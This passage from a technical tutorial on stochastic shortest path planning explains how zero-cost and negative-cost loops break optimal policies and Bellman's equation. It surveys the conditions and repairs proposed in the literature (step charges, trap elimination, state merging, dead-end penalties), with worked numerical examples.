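Correct values don't guarantee a good policy either, because actions can tie, as they do in the one-state example with an exit cost of −5. With the values in the first column, going from s4 to the goal costs 1 + 0 and going back to s3 costs 0 + 1. A policy that always goes back therefore chooses an action with the lowest total in every state, but it moves between s3 and s4 forever. The value of 1 at s3 is the cost of eventually taking the exit, which this policy never does.

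A planner therefore has to check separately that its policy reaches the goal. Bertsekas and Yu prove that a proper policy is the best of the proper policies exactly when its actions attain the minimum in the Bellman equation for Ĵ. Kolobov and colleagues build such a policy outward from the goal. They repeatedly pick a state that has no action yet and give it a best-looking action with some chance of leading to a state they have already handled. In the example, s4 gets the exit first, then s3 gets the move to s4.

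### When J* doesn't solve the equation

In the one-state example, J* is one of many solutions of the Bellman equation. Bertsekas and Yu also describe a problem in which J* isn't a solution at all. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 5 with equal probability, at no cost. Each of these leads into its own zero-cost cycle, and the agent has no other choices. The following costs produce the values in their paper:

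| Start | Costs of successive steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 1, −2, 2, −2, … | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| State 5 | −1, 2, −2, 2, … | −1, 1, −1, 1, … |

Neither running total has a limit, so by Bertsekas and Yu's definition the cost is the highest recurring level, which is 1 from either state. The Bellman equation requires the cost at state 1 to be the average of these, ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. But from state 1, one branch is always at 1 when the other is at −1, so the expected cost after any number of steps is 0. This makes J* at state 1 equal to 0, and the equation fails. It also fails if the lowest recurring level is used, because each branch then costs −1 while state 1 still costs 0.

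Adding an exit with a cost of 3 to every state doesn't change J*, but it creates proper policies, which are certain to terminate. The best proper policy exits when its running total is −1, so Ĵ, the lowest cost among proper policies, is −1 + 3 = 2 at state 1. Unlike J*, Ĵ satisfies Bellman's equation, as it always does under Bertsekas and Yu's assumptions.

The failure requires both randomness and a mix of positive and negative costs. If every action has one certain result, the total cost from a state is the first cost plus the total from the next state, and the equation holds. If all costs have the same sign, each running total moves in only one direction and has a limit, possibly an infinite one, so the average of the limits equals the limit of the averages. In the example, two branches peak at different times, and averaging them removes the peaks.

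In a variation by Bertsekas and Yu, the agent chooses between states 2 and 5, and either choice costs 1. If it may toss a coin to decide, its average cost falls to 0, although every run still alternates between 1 and −1. Randomising among proper policies, however, never lowers Ĵ.

### Learning whether a loop is really free

So far, the planner has been given every probability. If it has to estimate them from samples, a zero-cost loop can make it impossible to find a good policy with any finite number of samples.

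*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, a 2021 conference paper, considers a learner that knows the states, actions and costs but not the transition probabilities. All costs lie between 0 and 1. The learner can give a simulator a state and an action and receive a randomly drawn next state. It must then return a policy whose expected cost from every state is within ε of the optimum, but it is allowed to fail with a small probability.

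When the minimum cost c is positive, the paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard. With the numbers of states, actions and possible next states fixed, the main term in its number of draws grows roughly as B³/(cε²), where B is the highest optimal cost of any state. This bound goes to infinity as c approaches zero, and the paper leaves open whether any finite number of draws is enough when c is zero. For that case, it sets an easier standard that compares the learner's policy only with policies whose expected time to the goal is within a fixed multiple of the shortest possible.

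Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, answer the open question: in some problems with a minimum cost of zero, no finite number of draws is enough. Their proof uses two states. In s0 the agent can wait, which costs nothing, or leave for the goal at a cost of ½. In s1 every action leads to the goal at a cost of 1. Suppose a learner makes n draws, and waiting leads back to s0 every time. The results fit all three of these problems:

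| What waiting in s0 does | Cost of always waiting | Cost of leaving | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leads back to s0 | 0 | ½ | Either |
| Leads to s1 with probability 1/n | 1 | ½ | Leave |
| Leads to the goal with probability 1/n | 0 | ½ | Wait |

In the first problem, waiting is acceptable even though it never reaches the goal, because it costs less than the cheapest proper policy, which is the standard's benchmark. In the other two, the wrong answer costs ½ too much. The learner isn't told which problem it faces, and n draws miss an event of probability 1/n about 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues allow a failure rate below 1/16, or about 6%, so the learner fails the standard in at least one of the problems. No fixed number of draws is enough, because for any number there is a pair of problems with a correspondingly rarer event.

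The proof depends on waiting being free, which makes an escape after a million years as good as an immediate one. If each wait instead costs 0.001 and leads to the goal with probability p, always waiting has an expected cost of 0.001/p, which is less than ½ only if p is above 0.002. The learner can then ignore rarer escapes, and 2,500 draws would miss an escape of probability 0.002 less than 1% of the time.

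The problem can become learnable again if the learner has prior knowledge, for example that the optimal policy takes at most 1,000 steps on average. It can then rule out the third problem whenever n is above 1,000, and leaving is acceptable in both of the others. Chen and colleagues also consider a learner that lacks this knowledge but only has to match the policies that take at most T steps on average. The number of draws their algorithm needs then grows roughly as TB²/ε², where B is now the highest cost under that time limit. The bound in the 2021 paper grows as 1/ε³.

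A time limit can change which policy is best. In another of their examples, one action leads straight to the goal at a cost of 1, while a free action reaches it with probability ⅓. Without a limit, the agent should always take the free action, which reaches the goal in three steps on average. If the average can be at most two steps, the best policy takes the free action with probability ¾ at each step, at an expected total cost of ½.

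A learner that never has to commit to one policy can also avoid the impossibility result. Some algorithms have bounds on regret, the extra cost incurred during learning, that hold even when some actions cost nothing and the learner has no prior knowledge. In the two-state problem, such a learner can wait at no cost and switch policies later. If waiting ever leads to s1, the learner's cost is ½ higher than if it had left, and it can leave immediately on its next attempt.

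## Restrictions that guarantee a finite optimal plan

The simplest way to rule out endless plans is to require every action to cost at least some fixed amount c_min above zero. A policy that takes N steps on average then has an expected cost of at least c_min × N. An optimal policy costs no more than any other, so if some policy has an expected cost of C, an optimal one takes at most C/c_min steps on average. For example, if a robot has a route that costs 60 and no action costs less than 0.5, an optimal policy takes at most 120 steps on average, though a single run may take longer.

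Under this condition, a policy that might never stop has an infinite expected cost. So if there are finitely many states and actions, and some policy is proper, an optimal policy exists and is certain to reach the goal. Checking the condition requires only looking at each cost. But it excludes harmless problems in which some action has a negative cost, such as the driver's crate problem when a new crate costs 3.

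A similar bound holds when the agent's estimates of J* have small errors. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) studies an agent that chooses actions using such estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the agent may underestimate the chosen action's cost by ε and overestimate the best action's cost by ε. The true cost of finishing then falls by at least c_min − 2ε per step on average. If c_min − 2ε is positive, the agent reaches the goal in at most J*/(c_min − 2ε) expected steps.

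With a cost of 1 per step, the error has to be below one half. Suppose an agent is two steps from the goal and can either move closer or stay put. The true cost of finishing is 2 from its current state and 1 from the next. If it estimates both at 1.5, staying and moving both appear to cost 2.5, and the agent may stay forever.

### Positive costs that shrink

If there are finitely many states and actions and all costs are positive, then a smallest cost, c_min, exists. With infinitely many states, it may not. Suppose an agent can leave from any state at a cost of 2, or go on to a new state at a cost of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Going on forever costs 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Leaving at once costs 2, leaving after one step costs 2.5, and leaving after two costs 2.75.

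So J* is 1 and Ĵ is 2, and the best policy never stops. Every action has a positive cost and the agent never visits a state twice, so no restriction on cycles would rule this problem out. Requiring every action to cost at least one millionth would rule it out, because an endless plan would then have infinite cost.

### The theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis

Eaton and Zadeh, who introduced the stochastic shortest path problem in 1962 to intercept a randomly moving target, assumed positive costs. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, replaced this with a condition on whole policies:

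- at least one stationary policy is proper, and
- every improper stationary policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

Individual actions can now cost nothing or bring a gain. When outcomes are certain, the condition means that the agent can reach the goal from every state and that every cycle outside the goal has a positive total cost. The crate problem satisfies it when a crate costs 3, but not when a crate costs 2 or less.

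With finitely many states and actions, the theorem guarantees that J* is finite and is the only solution of the Bellman equation. A stationary policy is optimal exactly when its actions attain the minimum in that equation, and every such policy is proper. Value iteration finds J* from any starting guess, and policy iteration finds an optimal policy if it starts from a proper one.

The proof depends on one inequality. Suppose each state s has a number J(s), with J = 0 at the goal, and some stationary policy satisfies

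J(s) ≥ cost of the policy's action in s + expected J of the next state.

Applying this t times shows that J(s) is at least the expected cost of the first t steps plus the expected J of the state after them. That expected J is at least the smallest of the finitely many J values, so from every state, the expected cost of the first t steps stays below a fixed limit for all t. Under an improper policy, the expected cost from some state would exceed any limit, so the policy must be proper.

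Policy iteration finds a solution of the Bellman equation if it starts from a proper policy and changes an action only where another is cheaper. The old policy's costs satisfy the inequality for the new policy, so the new policy is also proper, and it costs less from at least one state and no more from any other. There are finitely many stationary policies, so the process ends, and the final policy's costs solve the equation.

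Now suppose J and J′ are both solutions. The actions that attain the minimum for J′ form a policy that satisfies the inequality, so the policy is proper and J′ is its cost. Since J is a minimum over all actions, it is at most the expected cost of following this policy for t steps plus the expected value of J at the state reached. As t grows, the probability that the agent has reached the goal approaches 1, so the last term goes to zero and J is at most J′. Swapping J and J′ gives the opposite inequality, so they are equal.

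The remaining step is to show that no policy of any kind does better. Under any policy, the expected cost of the first t steps is at least the result of t rounds of value iteration from zero. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that value iteration converges by bounding any starting guess between two others. As value iteration proceeds, the lower one only rises, the upper one only falls, and both approach the unique solution.

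The one-state example with a free loop shows why the proof needs the condition on improper policies. The number J = 3 satisfies the inequality for looping, since 3 ≥ 0 + 3. But looping costs 0, not infinity, so satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee that the policy is proper. The theorem also excludes optimal stopping problems, in which waiting is free and stopping brings a gain, because never stopping is a bad policy that costs 0.

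If a state has infinitely many actions, the theorem also requires the set of actions to include its limit points, and costs and probabilities to vary in a suitably continuous way. The blackmailer's set of demands leaves out a limit point, because demands can approach zero but not reach it. Allowing a demand of zero would fix this, but demanding zero forever would then be an improper policy with a cost of 0, which violates the theorem's requirement on improper policies.

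### When every policy stops

The theorem doesn't cover how fast value iteration converges, and a loop with a very small cost can make it slow. Faster convergence is guaranteed if every stationary policy is proper, as in a game with a fixed maximum number of moves. Each round then reduces the error, measured with suitable weights on the states, by at least a fixed factor, a property called contraction. Costs can have any sign in this case because no loop can last forever.

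This condition and a minimum action cost both imply the 1991 condition, but neither implies the other. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) assumes that every stationary policy is proper, including those that choose actions at random. According to *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026), the 1991 condition may not be enough to prove convergence rates, because such proofs typically rely on contraction.

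Starting value iteration from a high guess can make up for some of this. Bertsekas and Yu prove that if J* is finite and some proper policy attains Ĵ, value iteration from any guess at or above Ĵ reduces the error by a fixed factor per round.

### Allowing loops that cost nothing

Bertsekas and Yu still require that a proper policy exists, but they replace the requirement that improper policies have infinite cost with the requirement that J* is finite. This allows the free loop and still excludes the loop that costs −1.

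The proof adds a small cost δ to every step. Since J* is finite, no loop has a negative average cost, so adding δ makes every loop's average cost positive. The 1991 theorem then applies. In the one-state example with a zero-cost loop and an exit costing 5, looping forever now has infinite cost and leaving costs 5 + δ. As δ shrinks to zero, the optimal cost approaches 5, which is Ĵ, not J*.

Some proper policy attains Ĵ when there are finitely many actions, but with infinitely many there may be no best proper policy, as in the earlier example whose totals approach −1.

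Bertsekas and Yu also show that if a proper policy exists and J* isn't finite, the Bellman equation has no finite solution. For example, the equation for the loop that costs −1 is J = min(J − 1, 5), which no finite number satisfies. So any finite solution, even a false one such as J = 3 for the free loop, proves that the total cost has a lower limit.

Guillot and Stauffer require that the agent have some way to reach the goal from every state and that no transition cycle, their counterpart of a cycle for uncertain outcomes, have a negative cost. They prove that a stationary policy is then optimal among all policies with a finite expected number of actions, including policies that use memory or chance. Value iteration converges from a high enough initial guess. Policy iteration converges if it starts from a proper policy and changes an action only for a strict improvement.

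Guillot and Stauffer present their framework as a generalisation of Bertsekas and Yu's. It compares more kinds of policy, but for finitely many states and actions the two conditions admit exactly the same problems. If no transition cycle is negative, the theory of linear programming guarantees that there are numbers h(s) with

h(s) ≤ c(a) + expected h of the next state

for every action a available in s. The expected cost of any policy's first N steps is then at least h at the start minus the expected h after N steps. This difference can't fall below a fixed limit, so J* is finite. Conversely, repeating a negative transition cycle drives the expected cost to minus infinity.

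In the earlier casual job example, let h be 0 at the depot. The paid return costs −5, so h can be at most −5 when the driver has been paid. If the unpaid return costs 3, h can be at most 3 when the driver hasn't been paid. The inequality for accepting a job is then 0 ≤ 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 3 = 0.6, which holds. If the unpaid return costs 2, the right side is −0.1 and the inequality fails.

### A test for finite problems

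Kolobov and colleagues say that the 1991 condition on improper policies is hard to verify, and that most optimal solvers instead require every action to have a positive cost. But if a problem is small enough to write out in full, the linear program that Guillot and Stauffer use to look for negative transition cycles also checks the 1991 condition. The program finds the lowest average cost per step of any transition cycle.

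An improper stationary policy eventually stays in a set of states outside the goal, where its average cost is that of a transition cycle. If every such average is positive, the policy's total cost is +∞. If some average is zero or negative, a policy can follow that cycle from the states in it and head for the goal from all other states. That policy is improper, but its total cost is not +∞. The table assumes finitely many states and actions, and a way to reach the goal from every state.

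| Lowest average cost of a transition cycle | What follows | One-state example |
|---|---|---|
| There are no transition cycles | Every stationary policy is proper, and value iteration is a contraction | An exit and no loop |
| Above zero | The 1991 theorem applies, and an optimal policy reaches the goal | A loop that costs 1 |
| Zero | J* is finite and a best proper policy exists, but never stopping may cost less | A free loop |
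| Below zero | J* is minus infinity in at least one state | A loop that costs −1 |

The row for zero uses Bertsekas and Yu's definition of total cost. Baier and colleagues average only the final totals, so they also have to exclude fair gambles such as the coin game.

The linear program has a variable for every action in every state, which is a practical problem for heuristic search planners because they try to avoid listing all the states. Small errors in the probabilities can also change the answer. If the unpaid return costs 2, a circuit with a casual job costs −0.1 on average when the chance of payment is 0.30, but 0.04 when it is 0.28. A planner with a slightly wrong estimate could therefore put the problem in the wrong row.

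### Comparing only policies that reach the goal

Kolobov and colleagues weaken the requirements differently. They require a policy that reaches the goal with probability one from the starting state, but not necessarily from every other state, so the problem may contain dead ends. Since they compare only policies that reach the goal, they exclude any policy that stays in a zero-cost loop forever to avoid an expensive exit.

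In return, they restrict gains more tightly. Under every policy, the expected sum of all gains, ignoring costs, must be finite from every state the agent can reach. This allows the free loops in the reactor problem, because the agent gains 1 only once, when it succeeds, but it excludes the loop that costs −1, because the agent gains 1 on every pass.

It also excludes the crate problem at a price of 3. A driver who keeps buying crates for 3 and handing them in for 2 loses 1 per round, but the gains alone add up to infinity. That problem satisfies the 1991 condition. Kolobov and colleagues say their class contains all stochastic shortest path problems, which is true only under the stricter definition that most solvers use, where every action has a positive cost.

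Their class guarantees less to algorithms, too, since it allows the false solutions and traps described earlier.

### What discounting guarantees

With a discount factor γ, the weights on successive costs are 1, γ, γ² and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if every cost is at most M in absolute value, the total lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). The total is then finite, but the best policy may still never stop.

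Take the one-state example with a loop that costs −1, an exit that costs 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Looping forever costs −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Leaving after k loops costs

−10 + 15 × 0.9^k,

which is 5 for leaving at once, 3.5 after one loop and about −4.8 after ten. Every extra loop lowers the cost, so the best policy still never stops. The difference is that J* is now −10 and not minus infinity.

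Other loop and exit costs show that discounting can remove a problem, leave it in place or create a new one.

| Loop | Exit | Best without discounting | Looping forever at 0.9 | Leaving at once | Best at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Leave at once | 10 | 5 | Leave at once |
| 1 | 15 | Leave at once | 10 | 15 | Loop forever |
| −1 | 5 | Loop forever | −10 | 5 | Loop forever |
| 0 | 5 | Loop forever | 0 | 5 | Loop forever |
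| 0 | −5 | Leave, after any number of loops | 0 | −5 | Leave at once |

When the loop costs 1 and the exit costs 15, discounting makes an endless plan optimal, because it limits the total cost of looping forever to 10. When the loop is free and the exit costs 5, discounting leaves no cheapest plan even if the agent is required to stop. Leaving after one loop costs 4.5, leaving after two costs 4.05, and each further loop lowers the cost again. But if the exit instead brings a gain of 5, discounting shrinks that gain with each loop, which breaks the tie between leaving now and leaving later in favour of leaving now.

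Discounting also gives the blackmailer a best demand. With a discount factor of 0.9, demanding u every round has a total cost of −u/(0.1 + 0.9u²). This is lowest at u = 1/3, where it is about −1.67. At that demand, the victim refuses after nine rounds on average.

A discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Every policy in that version is proper, meaning it eventually ends with probability 1, so the Bellman equation has a single solution and value iteration is a contraction. But the agent may never choose to end the process. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always loops and never takes the exit is still stopped by chance after ten steps on average.

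### Infinitely many states

Bertsekas (2017) extends the comparison of J* and Ĵ to problems with infinitely many states and actions and no negative costs in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. He counts a policy as proper from a given state if its expected number of steps and expected cost are both finite. J* remains the smallest nonnegative solution of the Bellman equation, but Ĵ is no longer always the largest.

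Suppose the state is a positive number x, and each step either doubles x or ends the process, with equal chances and at no cost. The true cost is 0 everywhere, but J(x) = x also solves the equation, because ½ × 2x + ½ × 0 = x. Bertsekas excludes such false solutions if costs have an upper limit and some policy keeps the expected number of steps below the same limit from every state where Ĵ is finite. Ĵ is then the largest solution that is bounded on those states.

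In a finite problem with no negative costs, J* and Ĵ are equal if J* is positive everywhere outside the goal and both are finite in the same states. The proof requires a number c such that Ĵ is at most c × J* in every state. In the example with shrinking costs, J* is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on in successive states, while Ĵ stays at 2. The ratio Ĵ/J* doubles with each state, so no such c exists.

Even if J* and Ĵ are equal, the only optimal policy may be one that never stops. In another of Bertsekas's examples, the agent picks a number u from 0 to 1 at a cost of u. Any positive u takes it to the goal, while u = 0 keeps it where it is. Policies that reach the goal can have costs arbitrarily close to 0, so both J* and Ĵ are 0, but only staying forever costs exactly 0. Bertsekas leaves problems with infinitely many states and costs of both signs to further research.

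### The conditions in recent work

The 1991 conditions are still the usual starting point. They are standard assumptions in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations*, a paper on robots, and in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), a paper on problems with several ranked objectives.

Sometimes the structure of a problem makes the conditions easy to prove. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) plans the order in which to teach skills that build on one another. Each attempt to teach a skill takes time, and if it fails, the learner's state doesn't change. Learners never lose a skill, so the only possible loop is a series of failed attempts. The paper proves that every allowed policy is proper, so there are no improper policies to check.

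A learner's beliefs about a problem can violate the conditions even when the problem itself satisfies them. In *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) apply the 1991 theorem to an agent that represents its uncertainty about the optimal costs as a probability distribution. They find that the exact distribution doesn't favour improper policies, but an approximation that is easier to compute can give such policies substantial weight.

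Lee and Ryu need a different assumption for their work on methods that adjust action probabilities. They require expected total gains and expected total costs to each be finite under every policy. This allows the free loop and excludes the loop that costs 1, whereas the 1991 theorem does the opposite. They note that the assumption holds when language models are trained with a single finite reward at the end of each response. A cost for every word would violate it unless responses had a length limit.

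## Ways to repair a problem that has such loops

A designer who finds a harmful loop can change the costs, restrict the policies that the planner compares, describe the states in more detail or limit the number of steps. These repairs give different answers. The table applies them to the one-state example with an exit that costs 5.

| Repair | If the loop is free | If the loop costs −1 |
|---|---|---|
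| None | Loop forever | Loop forever |
| Charge 0.01 for every step | Leave at once | Loop forever |
| Compare only policies that reach the goal | Leave, after any number of loops | No cheapest policy |
| Forbid repeated states | Leave at once | Leave at once |
| Record in the state that loops after the first cost 1 | Leave, after at most one loop | Loop once, then leave |
| Require leaving within 10 steps | Leave at any step | Loop 9 times, then leave |

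### A small charge for every step

The small charge δ that Bertsekas and Yu add to every step in their proof can also serve as a repair. If J* is finite and a proper policy exists, the best policy under the charge, π, is proper. For any other proper policy μ,

Ĵ ≤ cost of π without the charge ≤ cost of π with the charge ≤ cost of μ + δ × (expected steps of μ).

The first inequality holds because π is proper, the second because the charge only adds to the cost, and the third because π is the best policy under the charge. As δ shrinks to zero, the right side approaches the cost of μ. Since μ can be any proper policy, both costs of π approach Ĵ. The charge therefore changes the problem from finding the cheapest plan of any kind to finding the cheapest plan that reaches the goal.

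With finitely many actions, a small enough charge δ per step gives exactly the best proper policy. If that policy takes T steps on average and every worse one costs at least g more, any charge below g/T is safe. A larger charge can reverse the order of two routes. Suppose one route costs 10 and takes 2 steps, while another costs 9 and takes 20. With the charge, they cost 10 + 2δ and 9 + 20δ, so when δ is above 1/18 (about 0.056), the planner picks the first route even though the second is cheaper without the charge. A very small charge, however, makes value iteration slow.

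The charge also removes the ties that can make policy iteration alternate forever. Bertsekas and Yu start policy iteration from a proper policy and lower the charge towards zero over the rounds. In the example with a free loop and an exit that costs −5, looping first costs δ more than leaving immediately, so the algorithm keeps the policy of leaving. In general, all the policies it produces are proper, and their costs approach Ĵ.

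A small charge per step doesn't fix a negative cycle. With δ = 0.01, a loop that costs −1 now costs −0.99, and J* is still minus infinity. To stop a cycle, the charge has to exceed the cycle's average gain per step. In the crate problem with crates at 1, the cycle gains 1 in two steps, so a charge of 0.6 is enough. But if crates were free, the cycle would gain 2 in two steps, and the charge would have to be above 1. Any such charge would also reverse the ranking of the two routes, making the direct road, which costs 8 in two steps before the charge, less costly than the detour, which costs 7 in three.

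### Charges in learning

The same method helps agents that have to learn the transition probabilities. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measure a learner's regret, which is its total cost over K attempts minus K times the expected cost of the best proper policy. They first assume that every action has a positive minimum cost, so a limit on total cost also limits the number of steps. For problems with free actions, they run the same algorithms after replacing each cost c with max(c, ε). If the best proper policy takes at most T steps on average, this raises its expected cost by at most εT per attempt, or εTK in total.

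A smaller ε reduces this distortion but increases other terms in the regret bound. In the first of Cohen and colleagues' two algorithms, the main term grows as √(K/ε), and the best choice of ε gives regret that grows as K^(2/3). In the second, the main term doesn't depend on ε, so they can set ε = S²A/K, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Regret then grows as √K, and they prove that no learner can achieve slower growth in general. With 10 states, 4 actions, a million attempts and T = 100, ε is 0.0004, and the distortion adds at most 0.04 per attempt, or 40,000 in total.

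*OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) reduces this further with an algorithm that plans using randomly drawn models of the transition probabilities. Its regret bound depends on the minimum cost only logarithmically, so ε can be as small as about 1/K. The total distortion is then at most about T, which is 100 in the example. But the algorithm needs an upper limit on the optimal cost, and the theorem assumes that every improper policy has an infinite cost from some state. The theorem therefore allows free actions but not loops that an agent can repeat forever at no cost. Cohen and colleagues do allow such loops.

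Both papers assume that no cost is negative. If some actions bring gains, replacing c with max(c, ε) would erase those gains. Handing in a crate would cost ε instead of −2, and the driver would take the direct road even when crates cost 3 and the cycle is harmless.

### Eliminating traps

Kolobov and colleagues leave the costs unchanged and compare only policies that reach the goal. Their algorithm, FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps), starts with optimistic guesses and works as follows:

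1. From the start state, follow the actions that look cheapest, and update the states along the way with the Bellman equation until their numbers stop changing.
2. Collect all the cheapest-looking actions in those states, including ties, and use them to find the traps, the groups of states without the goal that these actions never leave.
3. If no action of any kind leads out of a trap, set the cost of its states to infinity. Otherwise, calculate the cost of leaving by each exit and give every state in the trap the lowest of these costs.
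4. Repeat from step 1 until no traps are left, then build a policy outward from the goal.

Step 3 works because, in a trap with an exit, the agent can get from anywhere to the best exit at zero cost. If some action inside the trap brought a gain, the agent could collect it infinitely often, which Kolobov and colleagues' assumptions rule out. If some action had a positive cost, circling forever would have infinite cost and couldn't keep looking cheapest. The numbers outside the trap are optimistic, so the corrected numbers are too.

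In the six-state example, suppose FRET starts from the false solution (−4 at s0, −2 at s1 and s2, −1 at s3 and s4), which updates alone can't change. The cheapest-looking action at s0 leads to s1 and s2, which have no exit, so FRET sets both to infinity. In the next round, s0 rises to −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and its cheapest-looking action now leads to s3 and s4. Their only exit costs 1, so FRET raises both from −1 to 1. In the third round, s0 rises to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and now no traps are left and every value is correct.

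Kolobov and colleagues tested FRET on 15 problems from a 2008 planning competition, all about stacking blocks that may explode. In some of these problems no policy is certain to succeed, so they ignored action costs and maximised the probability of success. With 2 GB of memory, FRET solved six problems and value iteration solved four. FRET also solved the sixth problem faster than value iteration solved the fourth. Value iteration had to store every state reachable from the start, while FRET could skip many of them. Part of FRET's advantage may come from a separate program that recognised dead ends and improved its initial guesses. Some competition planners solved more than six problems, but they weren't guaranteed to find the best policy.

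### Merging states

Another repair merges each free loop into a single state before planning begins, keeping only the actions that lead out of it. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) describes this for an agent that maximises its probability of reaching a target. Merging each end component this way leaves the Bellman equation with a single solution. In the reactor problem, "rods in" and "rods out" become one state whose only action is to attempt the shutdown, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Kolobov and colleagues considered this approach, but finding every such loop in advance generally takes as much memory as value iteration.

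Merging only works if all the states in a component have the same value, which may not be true in a game. Suppose a player in one state can leave with a 0.9 chance of winning or move to a second state. An opponent controls the second state and can either send the player back or end the game with a 0.2 chance that the player wins. The two states are worth 0.9 and 0.2, so merging them would give a wrong value for at least one.

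When no cost is negative, Bertsekas and Yu find J* with a different merger, which combines the goal with every state from which the agent can continue forever at no cost. To find these states, they start with all states that have a free action, then repeatedly remove any state where every free action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set. This takes at most as many rounds as there are states. If J* is finite, the merged problem satisfies the 1991 conditions. In the one-state example with a free loop, the state becomes part of the goal, so its cost is 0. This repair suits problems where finishing is optional, because it counts free idling as a way of finishing.

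### Probability first, cost second

If every policy has some chance of ending in a dead end, no policy is certain to reach the goal, so a planner cannot limit its comparison to policies that are. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposes first maximising the probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, the planner then chooses the one with the lowest expected cost, averaged only over the runs that reach the goal.

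In his example, an agent can choose among four actions at the start. One leaves it where it is, and repeating that action forever has an infinite cost and never reaches the goal. Actions a1 and a2 cost 1 and 2, respectively, and each leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to an intermediate state. Action a3 costs −1 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the intermediate state. From the intermediate state, a final action costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or the dead end.

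| First action | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected total cost | Expected cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| a2 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| a3 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |

A planner that minimises expected total cost picks a3, which fails 95% of the time, while one that uses the new criterion picks a1. (The paper gives 1.85 for a2 because of an arithmetic error; the correct value is 2.05.) If staying in the dead end cost 1 per step, the expected total cost of every action would be infinite, but the other two columns wouldn't change.

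Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that every finite problem, even one with negative cycles, has an optimal stationary policy, because there are finitely many stationary policies and the successful runs of each have a finite expected cost. In the one-state example with a loop that costs −1, the best stationary policy is to leave at once, at a cost of 5. But a policy that loops 100 times before leaving also reaches the goal with certainty, and it costs −95. The proof therefore avoids the negative cycle by excluding policies that can count their loops.

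Finding the best policy is harder than proving that it exists. Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm first computes the highest probability of success from each state, then minimises cost using only actions that preserve this probability. He proves that this gives an optimal policy if every action outside the goal has a positive cost. If waiting were free, the planner might wait forever, because waiting also preserves this probability.

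The criterion also accepts any extra cost for the slightest gain in the probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, think this is appropriate for climbing Mount Everest, where failure may mean death, but not for getting to a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a cheaper flight with a connection might not, but missing the concert would cost only the price of the ticket. For such cases, they use a finite penalty D for failure.

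Suppose the jet costs 20,000 and arrives on time with probability 0.99, while the airline costs 300 and arrives on time with probability 0.8. With a penalty of D for arriving late, the expected costs are 20,000 + 0.01D and 300 + 0.2D, so the jet is better only if D is above about 103,700. Kolobov and colleagues show that with a high enough penalty, minimising expected cost gives the same policy as maximising the probability of success before considering cost.

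The agent can also give up and incur the dead-end penalty D whenever continuing would cost more on average. Without this option, a state with a small chance of success could cost more than a dead end. For example, if D = 100, an action that costs 1.01, succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end has an expected cost of 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01. The penalty doesn't repair a zero-cost loop from which the goal is still reachable, because an agent that loops there never enters a dead end and never has to give up.

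### Forbidding repeated states

If every action has one certain result, a planner can forbid plans that visit a state twice. This guarantees that a cheapest plan exists in any finite graph where the goal can be reached. The ban doesn't change the lowest possible cost if the graph has no negative cycles. If it does have them, finding the cheapest loop-free plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

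One of those problems is deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route from a given start to a given end that visits every node exactly once. It becomes a planning problem if every arrow in a graph with n nodes has a cost of −1, which also gives every cycle a negative cost. A loop-free plan has at most n − 1 arrows, so it costs at least −(n − 1), and it reaches that cost only if it visits every node. So the cheapest loop-free plan costs −(n − 1) exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian path, and a planner that could always find the cheapest loop-free plan quickly could also quickly decide whether such a path exists.

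In graphs without negative cycles, Bellman–Ford needs to store only one number per state. If the graph has negative cycles and the plan may not repeat a state, the best way to continue depends on both the current state and the states already visited. A planner could store a number for each combination of the two, but 20 states give about 10 million combinations, and 60 give more than 10^19.

Forbidding repeats also works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. The office robot fails to move one time in ten and has to try again from the same place, so a ban on revisiting states would stop it after its first failure.

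### Adding the missing fact to the state

An exercise in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* considers roads so beautiful that the scenery outweighs the time and fuel. Readers have to explain why people don't drive round a scenic loop forever, and define the states so that an artificial agent won't either. A view is worth less once the driver has seen it, so the state has to include which views the driver has already seen.

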